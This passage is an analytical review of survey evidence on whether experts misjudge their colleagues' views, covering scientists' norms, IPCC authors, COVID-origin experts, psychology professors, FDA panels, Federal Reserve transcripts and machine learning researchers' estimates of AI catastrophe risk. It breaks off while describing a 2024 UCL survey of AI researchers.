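Open science has a moral side and people like to think well of themselves, a problem that dominates the best-known study of how scientists see one another's conduct. The sociologist Robert Merton described an ideal of science in which researchers share their findings, judge work on its merits, put knowledge before personal gain and examine all claims critically. Each norm has a counternorm, such as keeping findings secret or judging work by the author's reputation. *Extending the Mertonian Norms* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2010) added two ideals, one of which was that quality should count more than quantity.

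Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007), in *Normative dissonance in science*, surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Their 2005 paper on the same survey gives response rates of 43 per cent for the early-career group and 52 per cent for the mid-career group. According to the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences, in *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*, respondents reported how far they agreed with the norms, how far they followed them, and how far other scientists did. The widest gap was between the ideals respondents endorsed and how they thought scientists typically behaved. On average, they thought other scientists followed the counternorms more than the norms. Respondents who described their fields as competitive reported more counternormative behaviour.

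The survey asked about other scientists' conduct, not their beliefs. It therefore does not establish that scientists are pluralistically ignorant about integrity, with most believing in sharing and fairness but thinking that most of their colleagues do not. A biologist could think that all her colleagues believe in sharing data but that most of them hoard it when a competitor is close, and she might be right. To show that scientists misjudge their colleagues' support for these norms, the survey would have needed to ask what share of colleagues endorse each one.

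The survey does allow a comparison between how respondents describe their own conduct and how they describe the typical scientist's. As with the Princeton students' comfort with drinking, the two averages should roughly match if both descriptions are accurate. Where respondents rate themselves above the typical scientist, they are judging themselves too kindly (self-flattery), judging others too harshly (a shared misperception), or both. The survey alone cannot show how much each contributes.

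Scientists may be partly right about their colleagues' misconduct and partly too pessimistic. In the 2005 paper, a third of the respondents admitted to at least one of ten serious kinds of misbehaviour in the previous three years, so scientists who thought that their colleagues cut corners had some basis for it. The true figure was probably higher, because people tend to under-report their own misconduct. But people also gossip more about misconduct than about good conduct, and a researcher will remember the one colleague who stole an idea for longer than the nine who sent her their data when she asked. She also knows the excuses for her own lapses but seldom hears other people's.

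Two comparisons help to separate these explanations. The first is between self-reports and outside evidence. Ferguson and colleagues' search mostly confirmed what social scientists reported about themselves, so bragging cannot be the main reason why respondents' own use exceeded their estimates of other people's. No one has made an equivalent check of the sharing and fairness that Anderson and colleagues asked about, and doing so would be difficult. The second is with questions on which no answer is flattering. Accepting the analytic–synthetic distinction does not make philosophers look more moral, yet they misjudged its popularity by 20 points, so shared errors about colleagues can evidently arise without vanity. But where the only evidence is that people think others behave worse than they themselves do, as in the 2007 study, self-flattery remains at least as good an explanation as pluralistic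 ignorance.

The belief may do harm whichever explanation is right. A scientist who thinks that most of her rivals keep their data to themselves has a reason to do the same, and Anderson and colleagues describe the gap between ideals and perceived behaviour as a lasting source of stress. A published audit might change her behaviour if her rivals share more than she thinks, but it would confirm her caution if they hoard data.

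### Climate experts and the shape of a false consensus

For *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (2024), Wynes, Davis and colleagues contacted 909 authors of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In late 2022, 211 of them (23 per cent) completed the survey. Respondents estimated four climate-related outcomes, then guessed the average answer their fellow authors would give. As a small incentive for accuracy, the five whose guesses came closest to the true averages could each direct $100 to a charity.

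| Outcome | Median personal estimate | Median guess about peers | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum warming by 2100 | 2.7 °C | 2.7 °C | 0.62 |
| Chance of reaching 3 °C by 2100 | 50% | 50% | 0.72 |
| Year of net zero carbon dioxide emissions | 2075 | 2070 | 0.55 |
| Carbon dioxide removed in 2050 | 5 billion tonnes | 6 billion tonnes | 0.78 |

The authors were pessimistic. About 86 per cent expected warming of more than 2 °C, the limit that governments promised in Paris in 2015 to stay well below. But they knew their peers were pessimistic too, since the median guess about peers matched the median personal estimate for both questions about temperature. Their pessimism was also public, as *Nature* had published a survey of IPCC authors with similar results a year earlier.

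The individual guesses were less accurate than the medians suggest, because people's guesses about their peers' views tended to follow their own views. Wynes and colleagues predicted this before collecting data, and the correlations were well above the average of 0.31 in an earlier review of research on false consensus. The experts who expected the most warming and those who expected the least both thought that the average expert was closer to them than they really were. A group can show this false consensus effect without any pluralistic ignorance. If half of a group expect 2 °C and guess that the average is 2.4 °C, while the other half expect 3.4 °C and guess that it is 3.0 °C, each person is wrong by 0.3 degrees but the average guess of 2.7 °C is exactly right.

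Some of the correlation is reasonable. An expert who has read the evidence and arrived at 3 °C has reason to expect that others who read it reached a similar figure. The correlations were similar among authors who study the physics of the climate, its impacts, or ways to limit emissions, so the effect doesn't seem to come from isolation within specialisms. Wynes and colleagues think it more likely that experts use their own understanding as a guide to everyone else's.

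On the other two questions, the experts shared a small error. They thought their peers expected net zero emissions five years earlier, and a billion tonnes more carbon removal, than the peers did. Wynes and colleagues call this weak evidence that climate scientists avoid sharing alarming predictions and so seem more optimistic to one another than they are. The size of the net zero error depends on whether the "average" answer the experts were asked to guess is taken as the median or the mean. The median of the personal estimates was 2075, but the mean was 2090 because some experts named very late dates. A guess of 2070 was therefore five years too early by the median and 20 years too early by the mean.

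The response rate was 23 per cent, so the sample could differ from IPCC authors in general. Adjusting it to match their gender, continent and field hardly changed the results (the mean net zero date moved from 2090 to 2088), but this cannot correct the results if the more worried or the more hopeful were more likely to reply. The survey also had no question about what the experts say in public, so it does not show whether anyone had been holding back.

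### A silent majority on the origin of COVID-19?

The debate over the origin of COVID-19 became the most prominent recent case of a supposed silent majority in science. In January 2020, the virologist Kristian Andersen wrote privately to Anthony Fauci, then a senior US health official, that some features of the virus might look engineered. In March, he and four co-authors published a paper concluding that no laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Andersen has said that further evidence changed his mind. Critics see the episode as a sign that many virologists privately suspected a laboratory accident but did not dare to say so.

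An anonymous poll can test part of that claim. In 2024, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts from 47 countries. On average, the experts put the probability that the pandemic began with natural transmission from an animal at 77 per cent, and that it began with a research-related accident at 21 per cent. About one in five thought an origin other than natural transmission was at least 50 per cent likely.

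These answers make a hidden majority for the laboratory explanation unlikely. Only a fifth of the respondents leaned towards it. For half of the experts to have done so, those who leaned towards a laboratory would have had to be about a quarter as likely to reply as the others, or three in eight of the respondents who favoured a natural origin would have had to lie on an anonymous form. Either is possible on such a heated subject, as is a combination of smaller distortions, but anyone who still claims a silent majority has to argue for one of these.

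The poll does not rule out a silent minority. One expert in five had serious doubts, and if most virologists believed that only one colleague in 50 did, there would be pluralistic ignorance in the weak sense. The experts' own probabilities don't show whether most virologists believed this, whether those with doubts kept quiet, or, if they did, whether they did so from fear or because they thought specialists in viral genomes knew better.

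The average also doesn't show how opinion is distributed, which matters in public debate. An average of 21 per cent could come from a field in which everyone thinks an accident is possible but unlikely, or from one in which a fifth are convinced and the rest dismiss it. In the first field, nobody thinks an accident is the likelier explanation, but hardly anybody is certain. If its members only ever state their conclusion ("it was probably natural"), outsiders and colleagues may think they are surer than they are. A poll that asks people to pick a side would miss this doubt, so asking for probabilities, as the institute did, is the better design.

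### Which questions produce large errors

Philosophers made their largest errors about positions that most of them shared. Of the seven positions with the biggest gaps between predicted and actual support, six were held by about 70 per cent or more of those who took a side. On the five questions where the average prediction was nearly exact, the leading view had between 54 and 66 per cent. Guesswork alone would produce some of this pattern, so a gap of ten points on a lopsided question is weak evidence that a view is hidden. A gap deserves more attention when the average prediction put the majority on the wrong side, as it did on aesthetic value.

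Errors also seem larger where opinion or practice has changed within a working lifetime, as it has with open science and perhaps with the analytic–synthetic distinction. Researchers form their picture of a field as students and update it slowly. By contrast, climate experts made almost no shared error about their colleagues' views on warming, a subject on which the IPCC publishes projections and journalists regularly ask experts for their opinions. Questions about other people's conduct also produce wide gaps, but these are the hardest to interpret because people flatter themselves when reporting their own.

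Another likely cause of error is that people have little reason to write about what they agree on. Journals publish disputes, so a philosopher who thinks that we cannot know whether the external world exists is more likely to have a paper to write than one who thinks that it plainly does. Only 5 per cent of the philosophers who took a side were sceptics about the external world, but the average prediction was 14 per cent. This error could arise without fear, because the majority had stopped mentioning what it took for granted. Anyone who judged the profession by its journals would have thought the question more open than it was. Large errors may therefore be as common on safe subjects as on dangerous ones, so the size of a perception gap is a poor guide to how much fear there is in a field. Measuring fear requires asking researchers whether they hold back and what they expect to happen if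 they do not.

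## Self-censorship in universities and votes in expert committees

Experts may keep a doubt to themselves because they are afraid, because they think the colleagues who disagree know more, or because their evidence is too thin to justify raising it in a seminar. These reasons look alike from outside, but they should lead to different behaviour when the setting changes. An expert who is afraid will give her view if nobody can trace it to her. One who is deferring will give it if she has to commit herself before she hears the others. One with thin evidence will report low confidence even on an anonymous form.

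### Psychologists and ten contested conclusions

Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, began by interviewing 41 scholars about which research conclusions were hardest to voice. The interviewees most often named genetic, evolutionary or other biological explanations for differences in outcomes such as careers and crime between men and women, or between Black and White people. The team used the interviews to write ten statements. Several were explanations of this kind. Others included the claims that academia discriminates against Black people, that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives, and that transgender identity is sometimes the product of social influence. Clark and colleagues take no position on which of the ten are true.

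In late 2021, researchers invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 leading American universities to take an anonymous online survey, and 470 answered at least some of it. Respondents read a series of statements and rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how confident they were that each was true or false. They used similar scales to rate how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about each statement, for example at a conference, and how strongly scholars should be discouraged from testing it.

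For every statement, some respondents were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Average confidence was within ten points of the middle of the scale for six of the ten statements. Average reluctance to discuss a statement ranged from 26 to 50. On nine statements, respondents who were more confident that the statement was true were also more reluctant to discuss it, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. The exception was the statement that academia discriminates against Black people, which respondents who doubted it tended to be more reluctant to discuss.

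Clark and colleagues conclude that this pattern could bias the perceived consensus, because people who think the statements are false do more of the talking. Suppose that half of a field believes a statement and half is willing to discuss it. If the correlation between belief and silence is 0.15, believers make up about 43 per cent of those who speak. If it is 0.50, they make up 25 per cent, and a listener would think an evenly divided field was three to one against the statement. These figures assume that people who report reluctance on a questionnaire actually stay silent. As with Noelle-Neumann's train test, nobody checked whether they do.

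The response rate was just over 10 per cent, which limits the survey's support for the claim about consensus. If professors who keep quiet at conferences also ignore questionnaires about taboos, the survey misses their views too. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that their results understate belief in the statements. Nonresponse could also bias the results in the other direction, since professors who resent being silenced have more reason to reply. The respondents resembled 300 randomly chosen members of the invited population, and the samples of four similar surveys, in rank, age, gender and politics, but this does not show whether they were unusually fearful.

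A low response rate usually distorts averages more than correlations, but it can distort correlations too. Suppose believers replied mainly when they felt silenced, while disbelievers replied for a chance to win the $100 gift card the team offered in a draw. Belief and reluctance would then be correlated among respondents even if they were unrelated in the profession.

### What the psychologists feared

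Clark and colleagues also asked respondents how much at risk they would feel of nine possible consequences if they shared their views on these topics. Respondents most feared being attacked on social media, with an average of 64 out of 100, followed by ostracism by some peers (55) and insulting labels (53). Being fired came last, at 18. Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring 'taboo' beliefs, survey finds* (2024) nevertheless opened by reporting that most professors censor themselves because they fear losing their jobs. Clark and colleagues partly invite this reading by stating that most professors hold beliefs they think would increase their risk of dismissal. They base this on the finding that only 40 per cent reported no concern at all about being fired, so the majority includes anyone who moved the slider even slightly above zero.

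Professors with tenure, meaning a permanent post, reported about as much reluctance as those without (averages of 40.0 and 40.6), and the two groups' fears did not differ significantly. Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure does not protect professors from the consequences they fear most, such as ostracism and insults. This is plausible, but some professors may have gained tenure partly by being discreet and then kept the habit.

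The same professors showed little support for punishing one another. They were asked how they would treat a scholar who offered a genetic or evolutionary explanation for gender or racial differences in socially valued outcomes. Average support was 93 out of 100 for ordinary scientific criticism, 15 for ostracism, 11 for shaming on social media and 6 for dismissal. They also tended to feel contempt for colleagues who campaign to retract papers on moral grounds.

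The fear of ostracism (55) could exceed the support for it (15) even if professors judged their peers accurately. Respondents rated their risk of ostracism by "some peers", which could be high even if only one colleague in 20 would take part. The survey measured first-order beliefs and fears, but it did not ask respondents what share of their colleagues would support ostracism or believed each statement. Without these second-order beliefs, it cannot establish pluralistic ignorance in either sense.

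Clark and colleagues leave open whether the fear comes from a false impression of what most professors want or from a realistic view of a small, active minority. Clark took the second view, telling Times Higher Education that a vocal minority had "intimidated the majority of professors into silence". Their survey is compatible with this but did not test it. The minority may not be tiny, and professors who expect trouble may have judged their colleagues correctly. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a 2023 review that Clark co-wrote, cites a national survey in which between 6 and 36 per cent of American faculty supported condemning or investigating peers who made controversial claims. In the same survey, 4 to 11 per cent had faced discipline, or the threat of it, for their teaching or research.

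Thin evidence is unlikely to explain most of the reluctance, because reluctance tended to rise towards one end of the confidence scale rather than peak in the middle, among professors who were unsure. Deference to other specialists is harder to rule out. A clinical psychologist may feel sure about a claim in genetics and still think that geneticists should be the ones to discuss it. The survey listed only penalties as consequences, so she could have explained this only in the general comments box. Some silent professors may also disapprove of discussing the subject. On four statements, the more reluctant respondents were slightly more in favour of discouraging research.

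### Drug panels that stopped voting in turn

Expert committees provide a different kind of evidence, because their members have to vote and their votes are recorded. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on difficult applications to sell new drugs. A panel typically has 11 members, sometimes joined by guests. It meets in public for a day and votes on questions such as whether a drug is effective. Until the summer of 2007, members voted aloud in turn and gave their reasons as they went. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the chairman called first on Dr Katona, who said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

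Since 2007, all members of the FDA's advisory committees have voted at the same time, at first by raising their hands and later by machine, and have explained their votes afterwards. The FDA said it was worried that early votes could sway later ones. In *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (2010), Urfalino and Costa point out that a secret ballot would also have prevented this, but that nobody seriously proposed one. Critics suspected that drug companies had bought influence over some experts and wanted to see how each member voted.

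After the reform, members could no longer see which way the panel was leaning before they voted, but they still had to defend their votes by name in front of patients, companies and the press. Their votes should therefore have changed if they had been following their colleagues, and stayed much the same if they had been afraid of the public.

In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) compiled 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions when members voted in turn and on 29 per cent when they voted together. Experts might agree for other reasons, such as clear evidence, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to estimate how many votes members had copied. In the model, each member forms a private judgement that may be mistaken, and some also consider the votes cast before theirs. The estimates suggest that about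 half of the members did so, and that about 9 per cent of votes cast in turn would otherwise have been different, or about one vote per question on a panel of 11.

Following earlier voters can be good reasoning. In the model, a member's private judgement is wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose a member starts with no opinion and her own reading of the trials is unfavourable, but two colleagues with equally reliable, independent judgements have just voted yes. Their votes make the odds 16 to 1 in the drug's favour, and her own reading reduces them to 4 to 1. If she only wants to be right, she should vote yes, but then the FDA doesn't learn that her own reading was unfavourable, which is the only information she could have added. This is the informational cascade described earlier, and it can happen without fear.

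Newham and Midjord's model cannot show whether such members were deferring to others' judgement or were uncomfortable about standing alone, because it assumes that everyone just wants to vote correctly. The differences between members are mixed evidence for deference. An estimated 55 per cent of temporary members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38 per cent of regular members. Regular members also had the most reliable judgement, so it was reasonable for the others to defer more. But patients' representatives, who had less reliable information than regular members, were the least likely to follow earlier votes, at 32 per cent. That estimate is imprecise, but if deference were the only reason for following, they should have followed more often than regular members.

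### Did the votes change, or the discussion?

The main reason to doubt the 9 per cent estimate is that the new rule may have changed what members knew as well as what they could copy. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, used the transcripts to examine this. A computer program placed words with similar meanings close together, and the study used the spread of each discussion's words as a measure of how many different matters the panel had covered.

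Discussions became broader after 2007. Members shared talking time more evenly, and the proportion of questions that mentioned a panel member by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent. The study's explanation is that members who cannot wait to see how others vote have more reason to ask them what they know. Broader discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity, and the rest was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If this is right, some of the agreement that Newham and Midjord attribute to copying came from narrow discussion.

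A smaller study, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, also suggests that influence begins before the vote. It examined one panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005 and found that members whose seats meant they spoke later were more often in the losing minority. Simple copying at the vote would make late voters join the majority, but the result makes sense if people who speak early in the discussion win others over. However, the study excluded unanimous votes, where copying might have been strongest.

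Both accounts of the 2007 reform compare the years before it with the years after. Every panel changed at once, so none kept the old rule as a comparison. The FDA was also tightening its limits on experts' financial ties to drug companies and facing criticism over Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn in 2004. Either could have made panels more willing to disagree. The fall in unanimity remained after adjusting for panel membership and when the comparison was restricted to three years on either side of the change, so a slow trend is an unlikely explanation. The claim about discussion is weaker, because a drug with several serious problems would produce both a wide-ranging debate and a split vote.

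Judging by the drugs' later history, the panels' advice may well have improved after the reform. It should have got worse if the reform had merely brought out poorly founded doubts. Of the drugs that panels recommended and the FDA approved, manufacturers or regulators later withdrew 6 of 70 from the earlier period for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and 5 of 145 from the later one. Among drugs that went on sale without the FDA's most serious warning label, 14 of 43 from the earlier period later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from the later period. After allowing for the shorter time that newer drugs had been on sale, the drop in warnings remained, but the drop in withdrawals could have been due to chance. The FDA's own reviewers may also have become more careful after Vioxx, which could explain some of the improvement.

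### Interest rates on the record

At the Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, publishing meeting transcripts had the opposite effect on dissent. The committee that sets interest rates decided to publish them in 1993, after its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that members would not explore half-formed ideas if they knew the public would read them.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modelled members who care about their careers and want to look competent. Publicity might discourage such members from dissenting. Suppose, for example, that three equally able members are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and two of them disagree with the third. An outsider who knows nothing else should give the lone dissenter a 30 per cent chance of being right. A member who wants a reputation for good judgement therefore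 has a reason to hide a minority view from outsiders, even if she would share it in a closed room.

Meade and Stasavage then compared the committee's deliberations before and after the decision and found that members had become less inclined to dissent. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, they add that off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions were frequent before 1993 and that members have since relied more on prepared statements.

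This is better evidence of reputational pressure than a survey can give, since it concerns what officials actually said. But it covers only one committee and one change of rule, and the committee may have had less to argue about in the later years. Prepared statements may also mean that members did more homework. And members who stop disagreeing in the meeting may still disagree. If they settle their differences in private conversations beforehand, the transcripts will show silence even though the members have voiced their disagreements and know each other's views well.

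Publicity does not always stifle dissent. Members of the FDA's panels voted in public both before and after 2007, but disagreed more often afterwards. Most are outside experts who mainly work elsewhere, whereas central bankers depend more on their reputation for good judgement with markets and politicians.

### Directors who thought they were alone

Of the cases in this section, the 2005 boardroom study by Westphal and Bednar comes closest to showing pluralistic ignorance among experts. Unlike the evidence from the drug panels and the Federal Reserve, it shows what members believed about one another. As an earlier section described, directors of struggling companies doubted their company's strategy but underestimated how many fellow directors shared their doubts, and the strategy continued.

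The main threat to this explanation is hindsight. When a company is doing badly, few directors want to say that they were enthusiastic about its strategy. If some claim doubts they never had, and honestly report that their colleagues seemed confident, the answers will show a perception gap where there was none. Self-flattery creates the same problem in surveys of scientists' conduct. Boards also keep failing strategies for other reasons, such as a powerful chief executive or the lack of a better plan. A director may keep quiet out of deference because she thinks the chief executive has seen figures she hasn't, even if she knows that most of the board is uneasy.

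A board or panel could separate these explanations by voting three times: confidentially before the discussion, confidentially after it, and then openly. A director who opposes the strategy in the first ballot but supports it in the second has changed her mind, whether because of the arguments or out of deference to the people who made them. A director who opposes it in the second ballot but supports it in the open vote is concealing her view. To test whether directors do this because they think they are alone, the chair could announce the second count before the open vote at randomly chosen meetings and see whether more directors then vote openly as they did confidentially.

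## What machine learning researchers say about AI risk in surveys

Commentators now often claim that many researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current artificial intelligence (AI), privately think AI could cause a catastrophe but hide this opinion, assuming that their colleagues would find it absurd. Several large surveys have asked researchers how worried they are, but only one, from 2022, appears to have asked how worried they think their colleagues are.

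### A field that predicted its own answers

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues applied the design of the philosophers' metasurvey to natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops software for handling human language. In May and June 2022, they asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with each of 32 statements, and what percentage of the field's active authors they thought would agree. They defined active authors as people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of 6,323 such people, 327 (about 5 per cent) replied.

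Respondents had to lean one way or the other unless they lacked the information, thought the question made no sense or preferred not to answer. For their predictions, they chose one of five ranges, such as 40–60 per cent. The table shows the percentage of those who took a side who agreed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and respondents applied their own definitions.

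| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of neighbouring fields, such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% |
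| Understanding the development, benefits and risks of AGI should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

The first two rows contain the largest errors in the survey. Both predictions are close to 50 per cent, which is what random guessing would produce. But if some respondents had known the right range and the rest had picked one at random, more than nine in ten would have had to be guessing to produce either figure, which is hard to believe of people who had been arguing about scaling for years. On the question about neighbouring fields, random guessing would have put 20 per cent of respondents in the correct top range, but Michael and colleagues report that only 11 per cent chose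 it.

Respondents who have no idea may choose the middle range instead of a random one. If 11 per cent had chosen the top range and everyone else the middle one, the average prediction would have been 54 per cent, almost exactly the actual average. The predictions about scaling varied widely, which suggests that respondents disagreed about how popular the idea was rather than sharing one false belief.

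Uncertainty cannot explain all the errors in these predictions. On 21 of the 32 statements, the average prediction lay between the true figure and 50 per cent, as it would if respondents were partly guessing. But most respondents expected linguistics or cognitive science to matter to the most-cited systems of 2030, while the average prediction was that less than half of the field did. This is one of the survey's better candidates for pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, although the average alone cannot settle it.

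Individual respondents knew less about their field than the averages suggest. Michael and colleagues asked them how confident they were in their predictions. Respondents who were completely confident were the least accurate, with an average error of 20.9 points, while those who were slightly confident were the most accurate, with 18.5. Someone who chose the middle range for every statement would have done better, with an error of about 17 points.

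Nonresponse bias could account for some of the gaps. Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents but only 35 per cent of the members of the field's professional association, and 37 per cent of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Academics made up 73 per cent of the sample and differed from industry researchers on some questions. That difference cannot explain the error about neighbouring fields, because 85 per cent of academics and 68 per cent of industry researchers agreed with the statement, and any mix of the two groups would exceed the predicted 53 per cent.

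The survey by Michael and colleagues does not show that misjudging colleagues kept anyone from working with neighbouring fields. They suggest a simpler explanation, that few researchers know how to get useful results from such work. They also suspect that critics of research quality may be less likely to voice their views in public, but allow that people may hear the critics and consider them unrepresentative.

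### What the field knew about AI risk in 2022

On the two statements closest to AI risk, the average predictions were almost exactly right. Michael and colleagues concluded that AGI was controversial and that researchers in the field knew this. In 2022, the only direct test of hidden concern about AI found no perception gap.

The match between predicted and actual opinion is less impressive for AGI than for catastrophe, because random guesses would have averaged 50 per cent, only eight points from the actual figure. An average near half can also come from a field split between people who think nearly everyone cares about AGI and people who think hardly anyone does. The average would then suggest that respondents knew the subject was controversial when they did not.

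Respondents' average prediction for the nuclear-scale catastrophe was 37 per cent, close to the true figure of 36. Random guessing would have averaged 50 per cent, so the prediction probably reflects some real knowledge. Respondents who weren't guessing could still have underestimated the figure. If a third of respondents guessed at random, the others must have predicted about 30 per cent on average, a slight underestimate. If half guessed, the others must have predicted 24 per cent, a considerable one.

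A majority could have been worried in 2022 without the survey showing it only if worried researchers were little more than half as likely as others to reply. They had no obvious reason to avoid an anonymous questionnaire that covered everything from peer review to carbon emissions. Because the survey was so broad, worry about AI is also unlikely to have drawn people to it. A poll devoted to catastrophic risk is more prone to bias from worried researchers either avoiding it or seeking it out.

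The wording of the statements matters more. "Plausibly" can mean anything from "conceivably" to "quite probably". Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something less extreme than all-out nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues think the figure of 36 per cent agreement understates serious concern about harm from AI. Others objected that AI systems do not make decisions, because people choose the data, the design and the use. The statement about AGI mentions benefits as well as risks, so people who are enthusiastic about AGI could agree with it as readily as people who are worried.

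Of all respondents, 87 per cent thought the field's future impact would be good on balance, and 23 per cent held this view but also thought a nuclear-scale catastrophe was plausible. A colleague who heard someone in the second group give a cheerful talk about the benefits of language technology would not have learned that the speaker also considered catastrophe plausible.

These results describe the field a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made AI a subject of everyday conversation. Opinions may have changed a great deal since. If they changed faster than people's impressions of their colleagues' opinions, as in the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, a gap could have opened that did not exist in 2022. The accurate predictions about AI risk are therefore good evidence against a long-standing, persistent misperception, but weak evidence about whether one exists now.

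### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI. It has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times, but has never reported asking them to predict one another's answers. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2022 survey had 738. In both years, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

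The third round, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was again 5 per cent, while the mean was 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more.

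About two thirds of respondents thought that if AI became better than humans at every task, good outcomes would be more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of something extremely bad, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of something extremely good. AI Impacts also asked about eleven less extreme scenarios, such as the spread of false information, and at least a third of respondents thought each one deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Most wanted more research on reducing risks, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

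AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, or 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was now 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

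The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but that exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few respondents change their minds. For example, if 51 of 100 people say 5 per cent and 49 say 10, the median is 5, but it becomes 10 if two people switch from 5 to 10. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by only about two percentage points.

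AI Impacts thinks its survey sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, the few that develop the most capable systems, because these companies publish less than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading scientists in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. If company researchers in general share these views, a survey dominated by academics will understate concern about this risk, but a hand-picked sample of 25 cannot show by how much.

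### Objections to the probabilities

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. They say the question reveals little about the uncertainty and diversity of opinion in the field and doesn't let respondents describe risks in their own way. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster.

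Machine learning researchers have no proven skill at predicting the fate of humanity, which is a problem if readers treat their survey answers as forecasts. But pluralistic ignorance concerns what people in a field believe, whether or not they are right. Colleagues can misjudge how many researchers believe the risk is 10 per cent even if that belief is ill-founded. A more serious problem for studying pluralistic ignorance is that respondents may have had no belief until the question required a number.

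Such numbers can be unstable, as answers to other questions in the same surveys show. In the 2024 round, respondents estimated an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when machines could do every occupation, they gave 2098. The answers are 56 years apart, though the two questions seem to describe much the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys.

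The answers about extinction varied less with wording. Some critics pointed out that only part of the sample, 1,321 people in 2023, answered the version that journalists quoted. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey was asked two questions about outcomes similar to extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of the four versions and 10 per cent for the fourth, so one odd choice of words is unlikely to have produced the result. The similar medians do not resolve O'Donovan and colleagues' complaint about the format, because all four versions still required a number.

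The other main objection is the low response rate. If researchers who gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the 51 per cent in the 2024 round would fall to about 26 per cent under the formula given earlier. If they were a third as likely, it would rise to about 76 per cent. The bias could run either way, because people who fear AI may want their views recorded, but according to the review of forecasting methods, these surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

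*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a self-selected audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before a public discussion of the subject. Their median answer was in the 40–60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent for the AI researchers. The two groups differed in many ways besides their interest in the topic, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. But if worried researchers had replied to AI Impacts as selectively as worried people attend such events, the researchers' medians should have been far higher than 5 or 10 per cent.

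### The three per cent who put extinction first

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, ran a survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people who had written recent AI papers on a large preprint site, and analysed 4,260 replies. They reported a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the replies they analysed came from about 4 per cent of those invited. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

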